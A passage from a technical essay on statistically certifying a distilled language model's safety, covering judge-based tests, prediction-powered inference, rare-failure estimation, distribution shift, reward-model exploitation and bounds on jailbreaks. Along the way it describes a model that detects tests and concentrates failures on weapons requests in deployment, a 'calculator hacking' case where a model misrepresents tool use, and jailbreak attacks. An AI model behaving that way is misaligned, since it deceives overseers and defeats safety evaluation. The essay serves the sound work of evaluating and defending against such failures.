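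Experts could instead check the model's outputs directly. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, the chance of finding no failures in 299 outputs would be at most $0.99^{299}$, or just under 5%. Checking 299 outputs and finding no failures would therefore be enough to certify, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. A model with a few failures needs a larger sample. With 1,010 checked outputs, the exact binomial test allows up to four failures, so a model with a true failure rate of 0.2% would pass about 95% of the time. The same model would pass the judge-based test only about 25% of the time with the same number of expert labels.

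*Noisy but Valid* gives a condition for the judge to be worth using when both samples are large:

$$R(1-R)(T-F)^2 > \alpha^2\,\frac{T(1-T)}{R}+(1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{F(1-F)}{1-R}$$

When the threshold is 25% and the true failure rate is 15%, the 90%/5% judge meets the condition, with 0.092 on the left side and 0.069 on the right. When the threshold is 1% and the true rate is 0.5%, the judge fails it, because the right side is more than ten times the left. The judge's false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2% before it helped, and a judge that good on safety questions would be unusual.

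A very safe student model produces few unsafe examples, so the company would probably take them from another model or write them itself. The judge may catch those more easily than the student's own failures, particularly if the student has trained against the judge.

### Prediction-powered inference

A related method avoids estimating $T$ and $F$ separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, wanted to let scientists combine a few careful measurements with many machine predictions. Applied to the company's problem, it starts from the judge's average verdict on a large sample and subtracts the judge's average error on the trusted one. Write $j(x)$ for the judge's verdict and $y$ for the trusted label, each 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With $N$ unlabelled outputs $\tilde x_i$ and $n$ trusted ones, the estimate is

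$$\hat R = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} j(\tilde x_i)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(j(x_i)-y_i\big)$$

The judge can be biased in any way, because the second term removes the bias on average. The method does require that both samples come from the same distribution and that nobody used them to build the judge. A 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(j-y)}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(j)}{N}}$$

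An ordinary confidence interval from the trusted labels alone has a width proportional to $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(y)/n}$. Adding the judge narrows the interval when the judge's errors vary less than the failures do.

With the same 90%/5% judge, 1,000 trusted labels and 100,000 judge verdicts, whether the verdicts narrow the margin depends on how often the model fails. If it fails 20% of the time, the judge is wrong on 6% of outputs, and adding its verdicts to the trusted labels narrows the margin from 2.5 percentage points to 1.5. Getting the same precision without the judge would take about 2,600 trusted labels. But if the model fails 1% of the time, the judge is wrong five times as often as the model, and adding its verdicts widens the margin from 0.6 points to 1.4.

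*PPI++* (2023) fixes the second case by giving the judge a weight, $\lambda$, chosen from the data. A weight of zero ignores the judge, and a weight of one gives the original method. For the 1% failure rate, the best weight is about 0.15, which narrows the ordinary interval by about 7%. So using the judge does not widen the interval here, but its 100,000 verdicts add very little to the 1,000 trusted labels.

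In *Noisy but Valid*'s experiments, prediction-powered methods usually certified more of the safe models than the paper's own test, which estimates $T$ and $F$, especially when the judge was poor. The paper defends its test as a way to diagnose what is wrong with a judge and help choose another. That seems a fair reason to estimate the two rates during development. For the final certificate, the company has little reason to give up the precision of prediction-powered methods, though when failures are rare it should use exact binomial limits instead of the usual normal approximation.

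### A full certificate

With the tools from the earlier sections, we can use mostly weak labels to compute a certificate for the student that the company wants to deploy. By the triangle inequality, the deployed student's error is at most the sum of three disagreement rates: between the deployed student and its compressed version, between the compressed student and the supervisor, and between the supervisor and the truth.

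Suppose the compressed student disagrees with the supervisor on 2% of the sampled training requests. The worked compression bound, for a 5,000-bit description and 456,285 training prompts, adds a penalty of 9.2 percentage points. The deployed and compressed students differ on 200 of 20,000 fresh unlabelled requests. Experts label 500 requests, and the supervisor gets 25 of them wrong.

| Comparison | Evidence | Upper limit |
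|---|---|---|
| Compressed student and supervisor | 2% observed, plus 9.2 points | 11.2% |
| Deployed student and compressed student | 200 of 20,000 | 1.1% |
| Supervisor and truth | 25 of 500 | 6.9% |
| **Deployed student and truth** | sum of the above | **19.2%** |

Each limit has at most a 5% chance of failing, so all three hold together with at least 85% confidence. Raising that confidence to 95% would increase the total to about 20%. Using only the company's 100,000 training requests would bring the total to about 27%, because the compression penalty would be larger.

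The compression step is unnecessary in this case. Supervisor labels cost almost nothing, so the company could have the smaller model label 20,000 fresh requests and compare the deployed student with those labels directly. If they differed on 400, the limit on disagreement would be about 2.2%. Adding the supervisor's 6.9% gives a limit of 9.1% on the student's error, with 90% confidence. Most of that total is the supervisor's error rate, which is added in full under the triangle inequality.

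### The same labels, used on the student

The 500 trusted labels give the correct decision for each request, so the company can score the student against them, just as it can score the supervisor. If the student gets 15 wrong, the exact binomial upper limit on its true error is about 4.6% at 95% confidence, compared with 19.2% from the full certificate and 9.1% from the shorter one. The binomial limit doesn't require a compressed model, a surrogate or any assumption about the supervisor.

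The direct test is better here partly because the student is more accurate than its supervisor, but it would do almost as well as the shorter certificate if the student were less accurate. If the student copied all 25 of the supervisor's mistakes and was also wrong on ten of the 500 requests where the two disagreed, it would make 35 errors. The direct test would then limit its error rate to about 9.2% at 95% confidence, compared with 9.1% at 90% confidence from the shorter certificate.

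Prediction-powered inference would not make the supervisor's labels useful either. The company could treat each disagreement between student and supervisor as a prediction that the student is wrong. But if the student disagrees on ten of the 500 requests and makes 15 errors to the supervisor's 25, it must be right in all ten disagreements and must have copied all 15 of its errors from the supervisor. The tuned weight on these predictions would be close to zero, and the supervisor's labels would add nothing to the trusted ones. A judge that makes different errors would be more useful for this purpose than the model that supplied the training labels.

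### When weak labels still help

Weak labels are most useful in training. Experts don't have to label the requests that the smaller model labels, so the company can save the trusted labels for testing. A direct test works however the student learned, and the student will score higher if it has corrected mistakes in the weak labels.

Using both kinds of label can also produce a better student than using trusted labels alone. In Li and Cai's model, training on $n$ trusted labels alone gives an average excess error of at least $\sigma^2 d/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels and $d$ is roughly the number of independent things the student has to learn. Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 1, $d$ is 1,000 and the company has 2,000 trusted labels. The excess error is then at least 0.5. If the best mixture of five weak supervisors gives an excess error of 0.05, using the trusted labels only to choose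 the mixture gives a total of about 0.052. This advantage disappears at around 20,000 trusted labels, because more labels reduce the error from training on them alone but cannot reduce the best mixture's 0.05.

Weak labels help with evaluation when failures are common and the judge is accurate, as in the 20% example. These conditions could hold for an early version of the assistant or a hard category of requests. Weak labels can also help the company compare supervisors, since choosing a mixture takes fairly few trusted labels.

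The company could also audit the supervisor once and then certify each new student by its agreement with the supervisor, but this saves less work than it seems to. For decisions to refuse or answer, the company can reuse the 500 trusted labels to test each student directly. If it fixes 20 students in advance and divides the 5% failure probability among them, a student with 15 errors still gets an upper limit of about 5.9% on its error rate. For written answers, experts would have to read each new student's output, and the old audit can't replace that work because the supervisor's error rate can change with each new student's answers.

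### When nobody can supply trusted labels

All of these methods fail if nobody can tell whether an output is safe. The company then faces the two worlds again, and more requests or weak labels will not tell them apart. It can only state an assumption and calculate what follows from it. In the example, supervisor 1's gain is one minus twice the coefficient of $v$ in the correct score. If the company is willing to assume that this coefficient lies between $-\rho$ and $\rho$, the gain lies between

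$$1-2\rho \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1+2\rho$$

Training on supervisor 1 is then certain to help if $\rho$ is below one half. In the two worlds above, the coefficient is 1 or −1, so $\rho$ must be at least 1 and the sign of the gain remains unknown. The calculation shows how tight the limit must be, but Li and Cai state that the limit itself has to come from outside the data and that agreement between supervisors does not establish it.

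The same problem can occur when labels exist but are unreliable. If none of the experts can read the coded weapons requests, the 4.6% limit could be false. *Noisy but Valid* warns that biases in the human labels carry over to its certificates.

Sometimes the company can get a correct label from someone who knows more than the reader, as "Eliciting latent knowledge" proposes for videos of tampering. For example, the company could commission coded requests and label each one by what its writer intended. But the commissioned requests would not have the same distribution as real traffic.

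## Certifying very low failure rates

The company tested its student directly on 500 trusted labels and got an upper limit of 4.6% on the student's error rate. For a failure as serious as giving out a working nerve-agent recipe, it might want a limit of one in a million. Such a limit is simple to calculate, but establishing it requires so many tests that researchers have looked for ways to estimate failure rates too low to observe by ordinary sampling.

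### The rule of three

Suppose the company runs $n$ independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It explains why 299 clean outputs were enough for a 1% limit. A limit of one in a million requires about three million clean outputs. Hoeffding's formula would require 1.5 trillion, because its margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

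The student also has to be much safer than the limit to be likely to pass. If its true failure rate is one in ten million requests, it has a 74% chance of completing three million tests without a failure. For a 95% chance, its true rate must be about one in 58 million. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about $4.7/n$, so the company would then need 4.7 million tests in total.

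The table converts these limits into expected failures over ten million uses.

| Clean tests | Limit on failure rate | Expected failures in ten million uses, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.1 |

Even the last row allows a 10% chance of at least one failure. To be 95% confident that the chance of any failure is at most 5%, the company needs about 58 times as many clean tests as there will be uses, or 584 million here. Large services are used far more than this. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day. At a failure rate of one in a million, every billion queries would produce about 1,000 failures.

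### Zero errors on the training data

The rule of three applies to a model fixed before the test. A compression bound can use the training examples instead, and it has a similar form for a model that gets all of them right. A model with a risk above $\varepsilon$ makes no mistakes on $n$ examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Giving each model its usual share of the failure probability, $\delta\,2^{-C(h)}$, and solving for $\varepsilon$ yields

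$$R(h)\le\frac{C(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

The numerator is the description length in nats plus a small term for confidence. With a 5,000-bit description and the 456,285 mathematics prompts from the earlier example, the limit is $3469/456{,}285$, or about 0.76%. The square-root form gives 6.2% from the same numbers.

Lowering this limit to one in a million would take about 3.5 billion examples, more than a thousand times as many as a direct test, because each bit of description adds about 693,000 examples. Even the 80-bit adapter for a safety judge would need 58 million. The compressed student would also have to get every example right. Zhu and colleagues' students kept at most 97% of their teachers' accuracy, so they were wrong on at least 3% of problems.

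### When the supervisor misses failures

A run without recorded failures is evidence of safety only if the checker would have recognised a failure. Suppose the smaller model checks the outputs, and the company knows only that at most one output in 1,000 is unsafe but wrongly passed. The student may never fail, or it may fail on one request in 1,000 and have every failure passed. The smaller model would record no failures in either case, however many outputs it checked, so a certificate based on its labels can't put the failure rate below 0.1%. Three million clean labels would give an upper limit of 0.1001%, and three billion would still leave it just above 0.1%.

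Lowering this floor to one in a million would take about three million trusted labels to audit the supervisor, as many as testing the student directly would take.

If the supervisor catches at least 999 of every 1,000 unsafe outputs of any kind, three million outputs without a flag would put the upper limit on the failure rate barely above one in a million. But establishing that catch rate at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 unsafe outputs, all of them caught, and a student that fails once in a million requests would need three billion requests to produce that many. The company would have to test the supervisor on unsafe examples from other sources, which may be easier to catch than the student's own.

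### Low stakes and high stakes

How low the failure rate must be depends on what one failure costs. Paul Christiano, a co-author of "Eliciting latent knowledge", calls a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Only average behaviour counts, over periods long enough to collect new data and retrain the model. Let $\rho$ be the most that any one decision can cost, $k$ the number of decisions before retraining can take account of it, and $T$ the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is to keep the total cost, compared with using an aligned model, to the order of

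$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

The loss per decision then falls as $T$ grows. If $k$ is 1,000 and the constant in front is 1, the loss is at most 10% of $\rho$ after 100 million decisions and 1% after ten billion. Retraining also lets the model adapt when the inputs change, though it may do badly for a while first. The standard proof of such a result covers convex losses, and Christiano argues only informally that neural networks would behave similarly.

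Certificates on average error suit low-stakes failures such as rude jokes. If 1% of answers contain one, the company can collect examples and retrain. But retraining helps only if the feedback is right. If the smaller model approves the jokes, the student will keep making them. Christiano also warns that even when stakes are low, a situation can deteriorate seriously through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

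In a high-stakes setting, a single failure, such as a model giving a user a nerve-agent recipe, can be unacceptable, and retraining afterward comes too late. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) argues that developers cannot rely on ordinary training to make such failures rare enough, partly because a model may receive many more inputs in deployment than in training.

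### Can a bound on expected harm cover both?

Expected harm weights the harm of each outcome by its probability, so it can cover jokes and recipes together if harm has a ceiling $B$. After $n$ harmless tests, the expected harm per request is at most about $3B/n$. If the worst outcome would cost a billion dollars, lowering this bound to one cent per request takes 300 billion harmless tests.

Without a ceiling on harm, no number of harmless tests can guarantee a finite limit on expected harm. Suppose a formula gives a finite limit $L$ after $n$ harmless tests. Consider a student that causes harm $M$ with probability $2/n$ and is otherwise harmless. Because harm has no ceiling, we can choose $M$ greater than $nL/2$, which makes the student's expected harm, $2M/n$, greater than $L$. The student still passes all $n$ tests about 13.5% of the time, and the limit is wrong whenever it does, but a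 95% guarantee allows the limit to be wrong only 5% of the time.

Lotfi and colleagues bounded a language model's loss by smoothing the model's predictions, but nobody can bound the damage from a chemical weapon that way. The company could cap the loss at some value, but its certificate would ignore any harm above the cap. It could also assume that larger harms become less likely at some minimum rate, but tests without a disaster provide almost no evidence for that. The company can use test data to certify how often failures occur, but it has to get a limit on the harm from a failure elsewhere.

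### Counting failures in simulated deployment

OpenAI has tried direct counting. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, using a model to grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

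In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues report that their predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with a browser tool while presenting it as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate after release was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product.

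OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

### Making failures more common

Importance sampling can estimate much lower rates. Instead of drawing from the ordinary distribution $p$, one draws from an altered distribution $q$ in which failures are common, and then corrects for the change. With $F(x)$ equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

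$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}F(x_i)$$

Suppose one kind of failure has a probability of one in a million under $p$ and 10% under $q$. About 100 of 1,000 samples from $q$ will be failures. Each has a weight of $10^{-6}/0.1=10^{-5}$, so the estimate is $100\times10^{-5}/1000=10^{-6}$, which matches the failure's probability under $p$.

Suppose the student can also fail by answering coded requests, with a probability of nine in a million under $p$ but only one in a million under $q$. In 999 of 1,000 runs, no coded failure appears and the estimate stays near one in a million, a tenth of the true total. In the remaining run, one coded failure with a weight of 9 pushes the estimate to about 0.9%. These rare high estimates make the method right on average. The company could guard against the usual underestimate by drawing half its samples from $p$, but by the rule of three,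 500 clean samples from $p$ would only bound the coded failure rate at 0.6%.

Wu and Hilton tested two kinds of importance sampling on small language models with one, two or four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight simple distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or English words. The rare event was the model picking one particular token as its first choice for the next token. They ran four billion samples per distribution to find the true probabilities, and chose events with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once.

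"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which can estimate a failure rate without finding a failure. The paper's main version of extrapolation splits the model's last internal activations into two parts that are uncorrelated in the sample, then treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real samples into about four billion artificial ones. If a failure requires both parts to be extreme, and each is extreme on one input in 10,000, the estimate is one in 100 million. But uncorrelated parts can still be extreme on the same inputs, in which case the true rate could be as high as one in 10,000.

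Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. However, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other events from the same distribution, and a company would not have those probabilities. They remain interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling has to find failures, and some failures are practically impossible to find. For example, nobody can find an input that makes a secure hash function produce a chosen output, but anyone can easily estimate how often that output occurs by treating the function as random.

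A later paper from the same research centre, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), replaces sampling with a layer-by-layer calculation of how a network's weights transform the distribution of its inputs. With as much computing as 5,695 ordinary samples would take, the method estimated the probability of events as rare as one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. However, these networks had random weights, and the method has good guarantees only before training.

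### Rare answers to a fixed request

A student can also fail because its answers are sampled at random. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

To estimate such rates, they added a vector to the model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse, then sampled from this unsafe version and reweighted the results. For rates around one in 10,000, this matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

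Small changes in wording had large effects. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated failure rate of the model Phi-4 was five in a trillion. The worst of 25 harmless-looking rewrites of that request had a rate of 1.5 in 1,000. A sample of 10,000 answers cannot confirm a rate as low as five in a trillion, but the rewrites show that a low rate for one wording is poor evidence of a low rate for another.

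Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead retrain the model to make the failure common. They tested the method on more than 300 events, such as particular tokens appearing in the output, with independently estimated rates down to one in a billion. For the rarest events on GPT-2, estimates from 128 samples after training were within a factor of about 16 of the independent estimates in 95% of runs, on average. So if the method estimates a rate of one in 100 million, the true rate could easily be one in six million. A competing method found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000, which a tester could easily mistake for safety.

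### Climbing towards a failure

Some methods estimate the rate of a rare failure in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, score each response for severity, keep the prompts that produced the worst responses, and search similar prompts for even worse responses. If each stage keeps the worst 10%, and 30% of the samples after four stages are failures, the estimated rate is $0.1^4\times0.3$, or three in 100,000.

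Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 responses and no access to the model's internals, so they could test commercial models such as GPT-5.4. But they measured overlong and repetitive answers, which vary by degree. A model may refuse a coded weapons request until the exact wording produces a recipe, with no partial failures to guide the search. The prompts also came from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

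*Weighted ensemble* methods also work in stages, copying promising partial answers and dropping others while keeping track of their probabilities. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) reports estimates from 5 to 13 in 100,000 in one set of tests, depending on which of the model's layers guided the search and when. Several of these estimates had a reported spread larger than the estimate.

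### Forecasting from the worst requests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts how bad the worst request will be when a model receives many more requests than in testing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that this method predicts how risk grows with scale and does not directly measure one rare event.

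They give each request an elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a random answer to it shows the bad behaviour. For the ten highest values of $p$, they plot the score $-\ln(-\ln p)$ against the logarithm of the number of requests and fit a straight line. Along this line, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor.

Suppose the elicitation probability $p$ is one in a million for the worst request in 100, and one in 100,000 for the worst in 1,000. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 13.8 to 11.5, which is five sixths of its previous value. Multiplying by five sixths twice more gives 8.0, so the worst request in 100,000 should have an elicitation probability of about 3.4 in 10,000.

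Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, mostly measuring the probability of one specific harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, whereas a valid 95% upper limit would be too low at most 5% of the time. The method also assumes that the tail keeps its shape beyond the observed requests and that future requests come from the same distribution.

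### Estimates above, bounds below

Each of these methods replaces the missing samples with an assumption, so none gives a proved upper limit on the failure rate of a trained language model.

| Method | Rates | Assumption in place of sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Wu and Hilton; Angell and colleagues; Yang, Mittal and colleagues) | down to 1 in a billion | the altered distribution covers every important way to fail |
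| Activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | down to 1 in a billion | parts of the activations are independent |
| Layer-by-layer calculation (Wu and colleagues) | about 1 in 570,000 | the weights behave as if random |
| Staged search (Eshra and colleagues) | depends on the severity threshold | milder failures lead to the severe ones |
| Tail forecasts (Jones and colleagues) | worst of up to 90,000 requests | the tail keeps its shape |

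The assumptions are more believable when failures are common enough for tests to check those assumptions. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) presents a method that learns which inputs are likely to cause errors and samples more of them. It reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate for models with error rates of 0.01% to 0.1%. Ordinary sampling can still check such rates, but checking a rate of one in a billion takes billions of runs.

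Importance sampling gives a proven lower limit on the failure rate. Its estimate is never negative and is right on average, so by Markov's inequality it is more than 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time. An estimate of one in 10,000 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at least one in 200,000. This holds even if the altered distribution misses some ways to fail or a weak judge overlooks some failures, as long as experts confirm each failure counted. The company could use this result to reject a student that fails too often, but not to certify a student as safe because its estimate is low.

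## When deployment inputs differ from the training sample

A certificate covers only the distribution its sample came from, and the requests a model receives change after release. The company therefore needs to know how much of the certificate still holds.

### Two transfer formulas

Write $S$ for the distribution of the test requests and $T$ for the distribution in deployment, and suppose that the correct answer to each request stays the same. The total variation distance between $S$ and $T$ is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of requests:

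$$\mathrm{TV}(S,T)=\max_A|S(A)-T(A)|$$

The requests that the student gets wrong are one such set, so

$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+\mathrm{TV}(S,T)$$

The other formula uses a ratio. If no set of requests becomes more than $M$ times likelier in deployment, the student's mistakes don't either, and

$$R_T(h)\le M\,R_S(h)$$

With a risk of 0.1% on the test distribution and $M=100$, the limit in deployment is 10%. To keep the deployment limit at 0.1%, the company would have to certify a risk of one in 100,000 on the test distribution, which takes about 300,000 clean tests instead of 3,000.

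Which formula is tighter depends on how the inputs change. Suppose coded requests grow from 0.01% of requests to 1%, and all others become proportionally rarer. The ratio $M$ is 100, but the total variation distance is only 0.99 percentage points, so the first formula gives a limit of 1.09% and the second gives 10%. Now suppose half of the tested requests never occur in deployment and the other half become twice as common. The total variation distance is 50 points, so the first formula gives a useless limit of 50.1%, but $M$ is only 2, so the second gives 0.2%.

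The company will rarely know the total variation distance or the ratio $M$. A classifier that can tell old requests from new ones gives a lower bound on the distance. If the classifier fails, the distance could still be large, because a better classifier might succeed. The ratio is even harder to estimate. A kind of request that is absent from 10,000 test requests could make up anything from zero to 0.03% of the test distribution. If it makes up 1% of deployment requests, $M$ is at least 33 and could be infinite.

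Both numbers also describe future requests. A user who discovers a phrase that defeats the refusals can send it repeatedly and post it online. The disagreement discrepancy described earlier needs neither number, but its assumption is least plausible against such users. Lamb and colleagues point out that the certified distribution may contain adversarial prompts and multi-turn conversations, so the company can include known attacks in its sample. The certificate then covers those attacks at their frequency in the sample.

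### Optimization causes its own shift

Training causes part of the shift. If a reward model overrates a kind of response that was rare in its own training data, a student trained to score highly with that reward model will produce such responses more often, so they will no longer be rare.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) use the term error-regret mismatch for cases where a reward model has low average error on its training distribution, but the policy that is optimal for it has high regret. A policy is a rule for choosing responses, and its regret is the true reward it loses compared with the best policy, on a scale from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst.

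Their example is a chatbot that can answer a dangerous request in many styles, including one that replaces every space with a cat emoji. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a single request.

| Response | Share of training data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful answer in plain text | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer with emoji | 0.1% | 0 | 1.1 |

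The reward model's average error is $0.001\times1.1$, or 0.11% of the range of true rewards. The best policy according to this reward model always gives the harmful answer with emoji, so its regret is 1. That answer is now 1,000 times more common than in training, and multiplying the average error by 1,000 gives a limit of 110%, which is vacuous.

In general, a training distribution is unsafe for an allowed error $\epsilon$ if some bad policy uses only responses that make up less than $\epsilon$ of the data. A reward model can then overrate those responses and stay within the allowed error. In some cases no training distribution is safe. For example, if the allowed error is 1% and 100 bad policies use entirely different responses, the data cannot cover all of them well.

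RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, measured by KL divergence and multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The best policy $\pi$ then gives each response $a$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{\hat R(a)/\lambda}$$

where $\hat R$ is the learned reward. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the reference policy gives the three responses the shares in the table. If the learned reward for the emoji answer rises from 1.1 to 2.1, the trained policy gives that answer 99% of the time, and the reward model's average error is still only 0.21%. A rarer answer needs a higher learned reward to overcome the penalty, but the required reward grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. Its weight in the average error shrinks in direct proportion, so a sufficiently rare answer can defeat any fixed penalty.

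### When low error is enough

The guarantee returns if the training distribution gives every possible response some probability and the reward model's error is small enough. Fluri and colleagues prove that regret stays below $L$ if

$$\epsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{range}(J)}{\mathrm{range}(R)}\cdot L\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)$$

Here $D(s,a)$ is the probability of request $s$ with response $a$ in the training data, $R$ is the true reward, $J$ is a policy's average true reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, which is zero for a single response. In the example, the two ranges are equal and the rarest response has a probability of 0.1%, so keeping regret below 10% requires an average error below 0.007%. The condition is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt2$, so a better proof could not relax it by more than that.

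For real text, the condition can't realistically be met. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token responses, so the least likely one has a probability of at most about $10^{-470}$. If training penalizes departures from the reference policy, a small enough error does guarantee improvement on that policy, unless the reference policy is already optimal for the true reward with the penalty included. The required error can again be far too small to achieve.

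These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model could satisfy the error limit, but not that training would produce one. Fluri and colleagues call them weak evidence about current methods. Still, because such a reward model is possible, low test error for a reward model cannot by itself certify the policy trained on it.

The company can avoid the problem by testing the finished policy on responses it generates, because that sample already includes the shift, but the test needs trusted labels. A reward model that perfectly fit labels from a supervisor that is wrong on 1% of responses would still have an average error of 1%, more than a hundred times the limit in the small example.

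### Errors that a model can place

A limit on average error restricts how many mistakes a model makes, but not which ones. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) raises this problem in its 2025 research agenda. The team wants proofs that a training process with enough resources will produce an honest system. A guarantee from learning theory would usually cover honesty in a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of cases and assume that the remaining failures are random draws from the data. According to the agenda, the worst case for safety is an advanced model that can control where those failures occur.

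Suppose the company certifies an error rate of at most 0.1%, which permits 10,000 mistakes in ten million requests, and 2,000 of those requests come from people who could act on a weapons recipe. If mistakes were random, the model would fail on about two of these requests. A model that could recognise these requests could fail on all 2,000 and the certificate would still be true, because that is only a fifth of the permitted mistakes.

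The company could certify dangerous categories separately, but only those it can recognise itself. A random test is a poor way to find the others, because a sample of 3,000 requests would more likely than not contain none of the 2,000. A model that could tell tests from deployment could behave perfectly in every test, without making any of its permitted mistakes. Its failures in deployment would then have zero probability under the test distribution, so $M$ would be infinite.

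UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs rather than relying on one. This would help if the failures differed between outputs, but not if the model failed every time it answered the same critical request. In a reply to comments on the agenda, the team describes a similar worst-case approach to human judges. It assumes that the judges are wrong on some unknown share of questions, then checks whether an adversary who chose those questions could reverse the final answer. If so, the procedure reports uncertainty. This is a more realistic model of weak feedback than random label flips, but it still needs an upper limit on the share of wrong judgements.

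### A bound on remaining jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something it was trained to refuse. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of open research problems, asks whether a PAC-Bayes or compression bound could put an upper limit on the probability of a jailbreak after training. The institute knew of no earlier work on this question.

Suppose the company fixes a list of a million attacks in advance, each rewriting a harmful request in a different way. It can define the loss on a request as 1 if any attack on the list succeeds and 0 if they all fail. This is a yes/no loss, so the rule of three applies. If every attack fails on 299 independently drawn harmful requests, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of such requests are vulnerable to at least one attack on the list. The test takes 299 million runs of the model, but lengthening the list doesn't weaken the 1%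 limit. The list can include automated searches that adapt to the model, as long as the company fixes the search procedure and its computing budget beforehand.

A compression bound could use the training requests instead. If a student with a 5,000-bit description withstood every attack on 100,000 training requests, the formula for zero errors would give a limit of about 3.5%. Testing every attack on every request would take 100 billion runs.

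An attacker who has seen the finished model can try an attack that is not on the list, and neither bound limits the chance that it works. How to cover such attacks is still an open question. Someone would have to define a class of attackers broad enough to include future ones but narrow enough for a model to withstand, and no generalization theorem supplies that definition.

Some defences come with a guarantee for one prompt at a time. SmoothLLM makes $N$ randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs the model on each and goes with the majority. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the probability that at least half of the copies fail to jailbreak the model. If each copy fails with probability $\alpha$, this is

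$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

If each randomly altered copy of a request has a probability $\alpha$ of defeating the attack, a vote over ten copies succeeds 99.4% of the time when $\alpha$ is 0.8, but only 37% of the time when $\alpha$ is 0.4. The proof calculates $\alpha$ from the chance that the random changes alter at least $k$ characters of an adversarial suffix, a string that the attacker adds to the request. This is reasonable for attacks that depend on exact spelling. A persuasive story that still works after a few typing errors would have a low $\alpha$, and voting would then help the attacker.

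### The claim that jailbreaks are unavoidable

A lower bound on jailbreak probability would restrict what any such certificate could guarantee. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) gives such a bound in a framework that also contains a PAC-Bayes bound. The framework splits each prompt into a concept, such as bomb-making, and a query, which is the wording around it. An attacker can change only the query.

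The PAC-Bayes theorem is about pretraining. It limits how far a model's distribution over possible texts is from the true distribution, and it concludes that a well-trained model will reproduce harmful text from its training data. For prompts with harmful concepts, which make up a share $\alpha$ of the data, the limit on the average distance is

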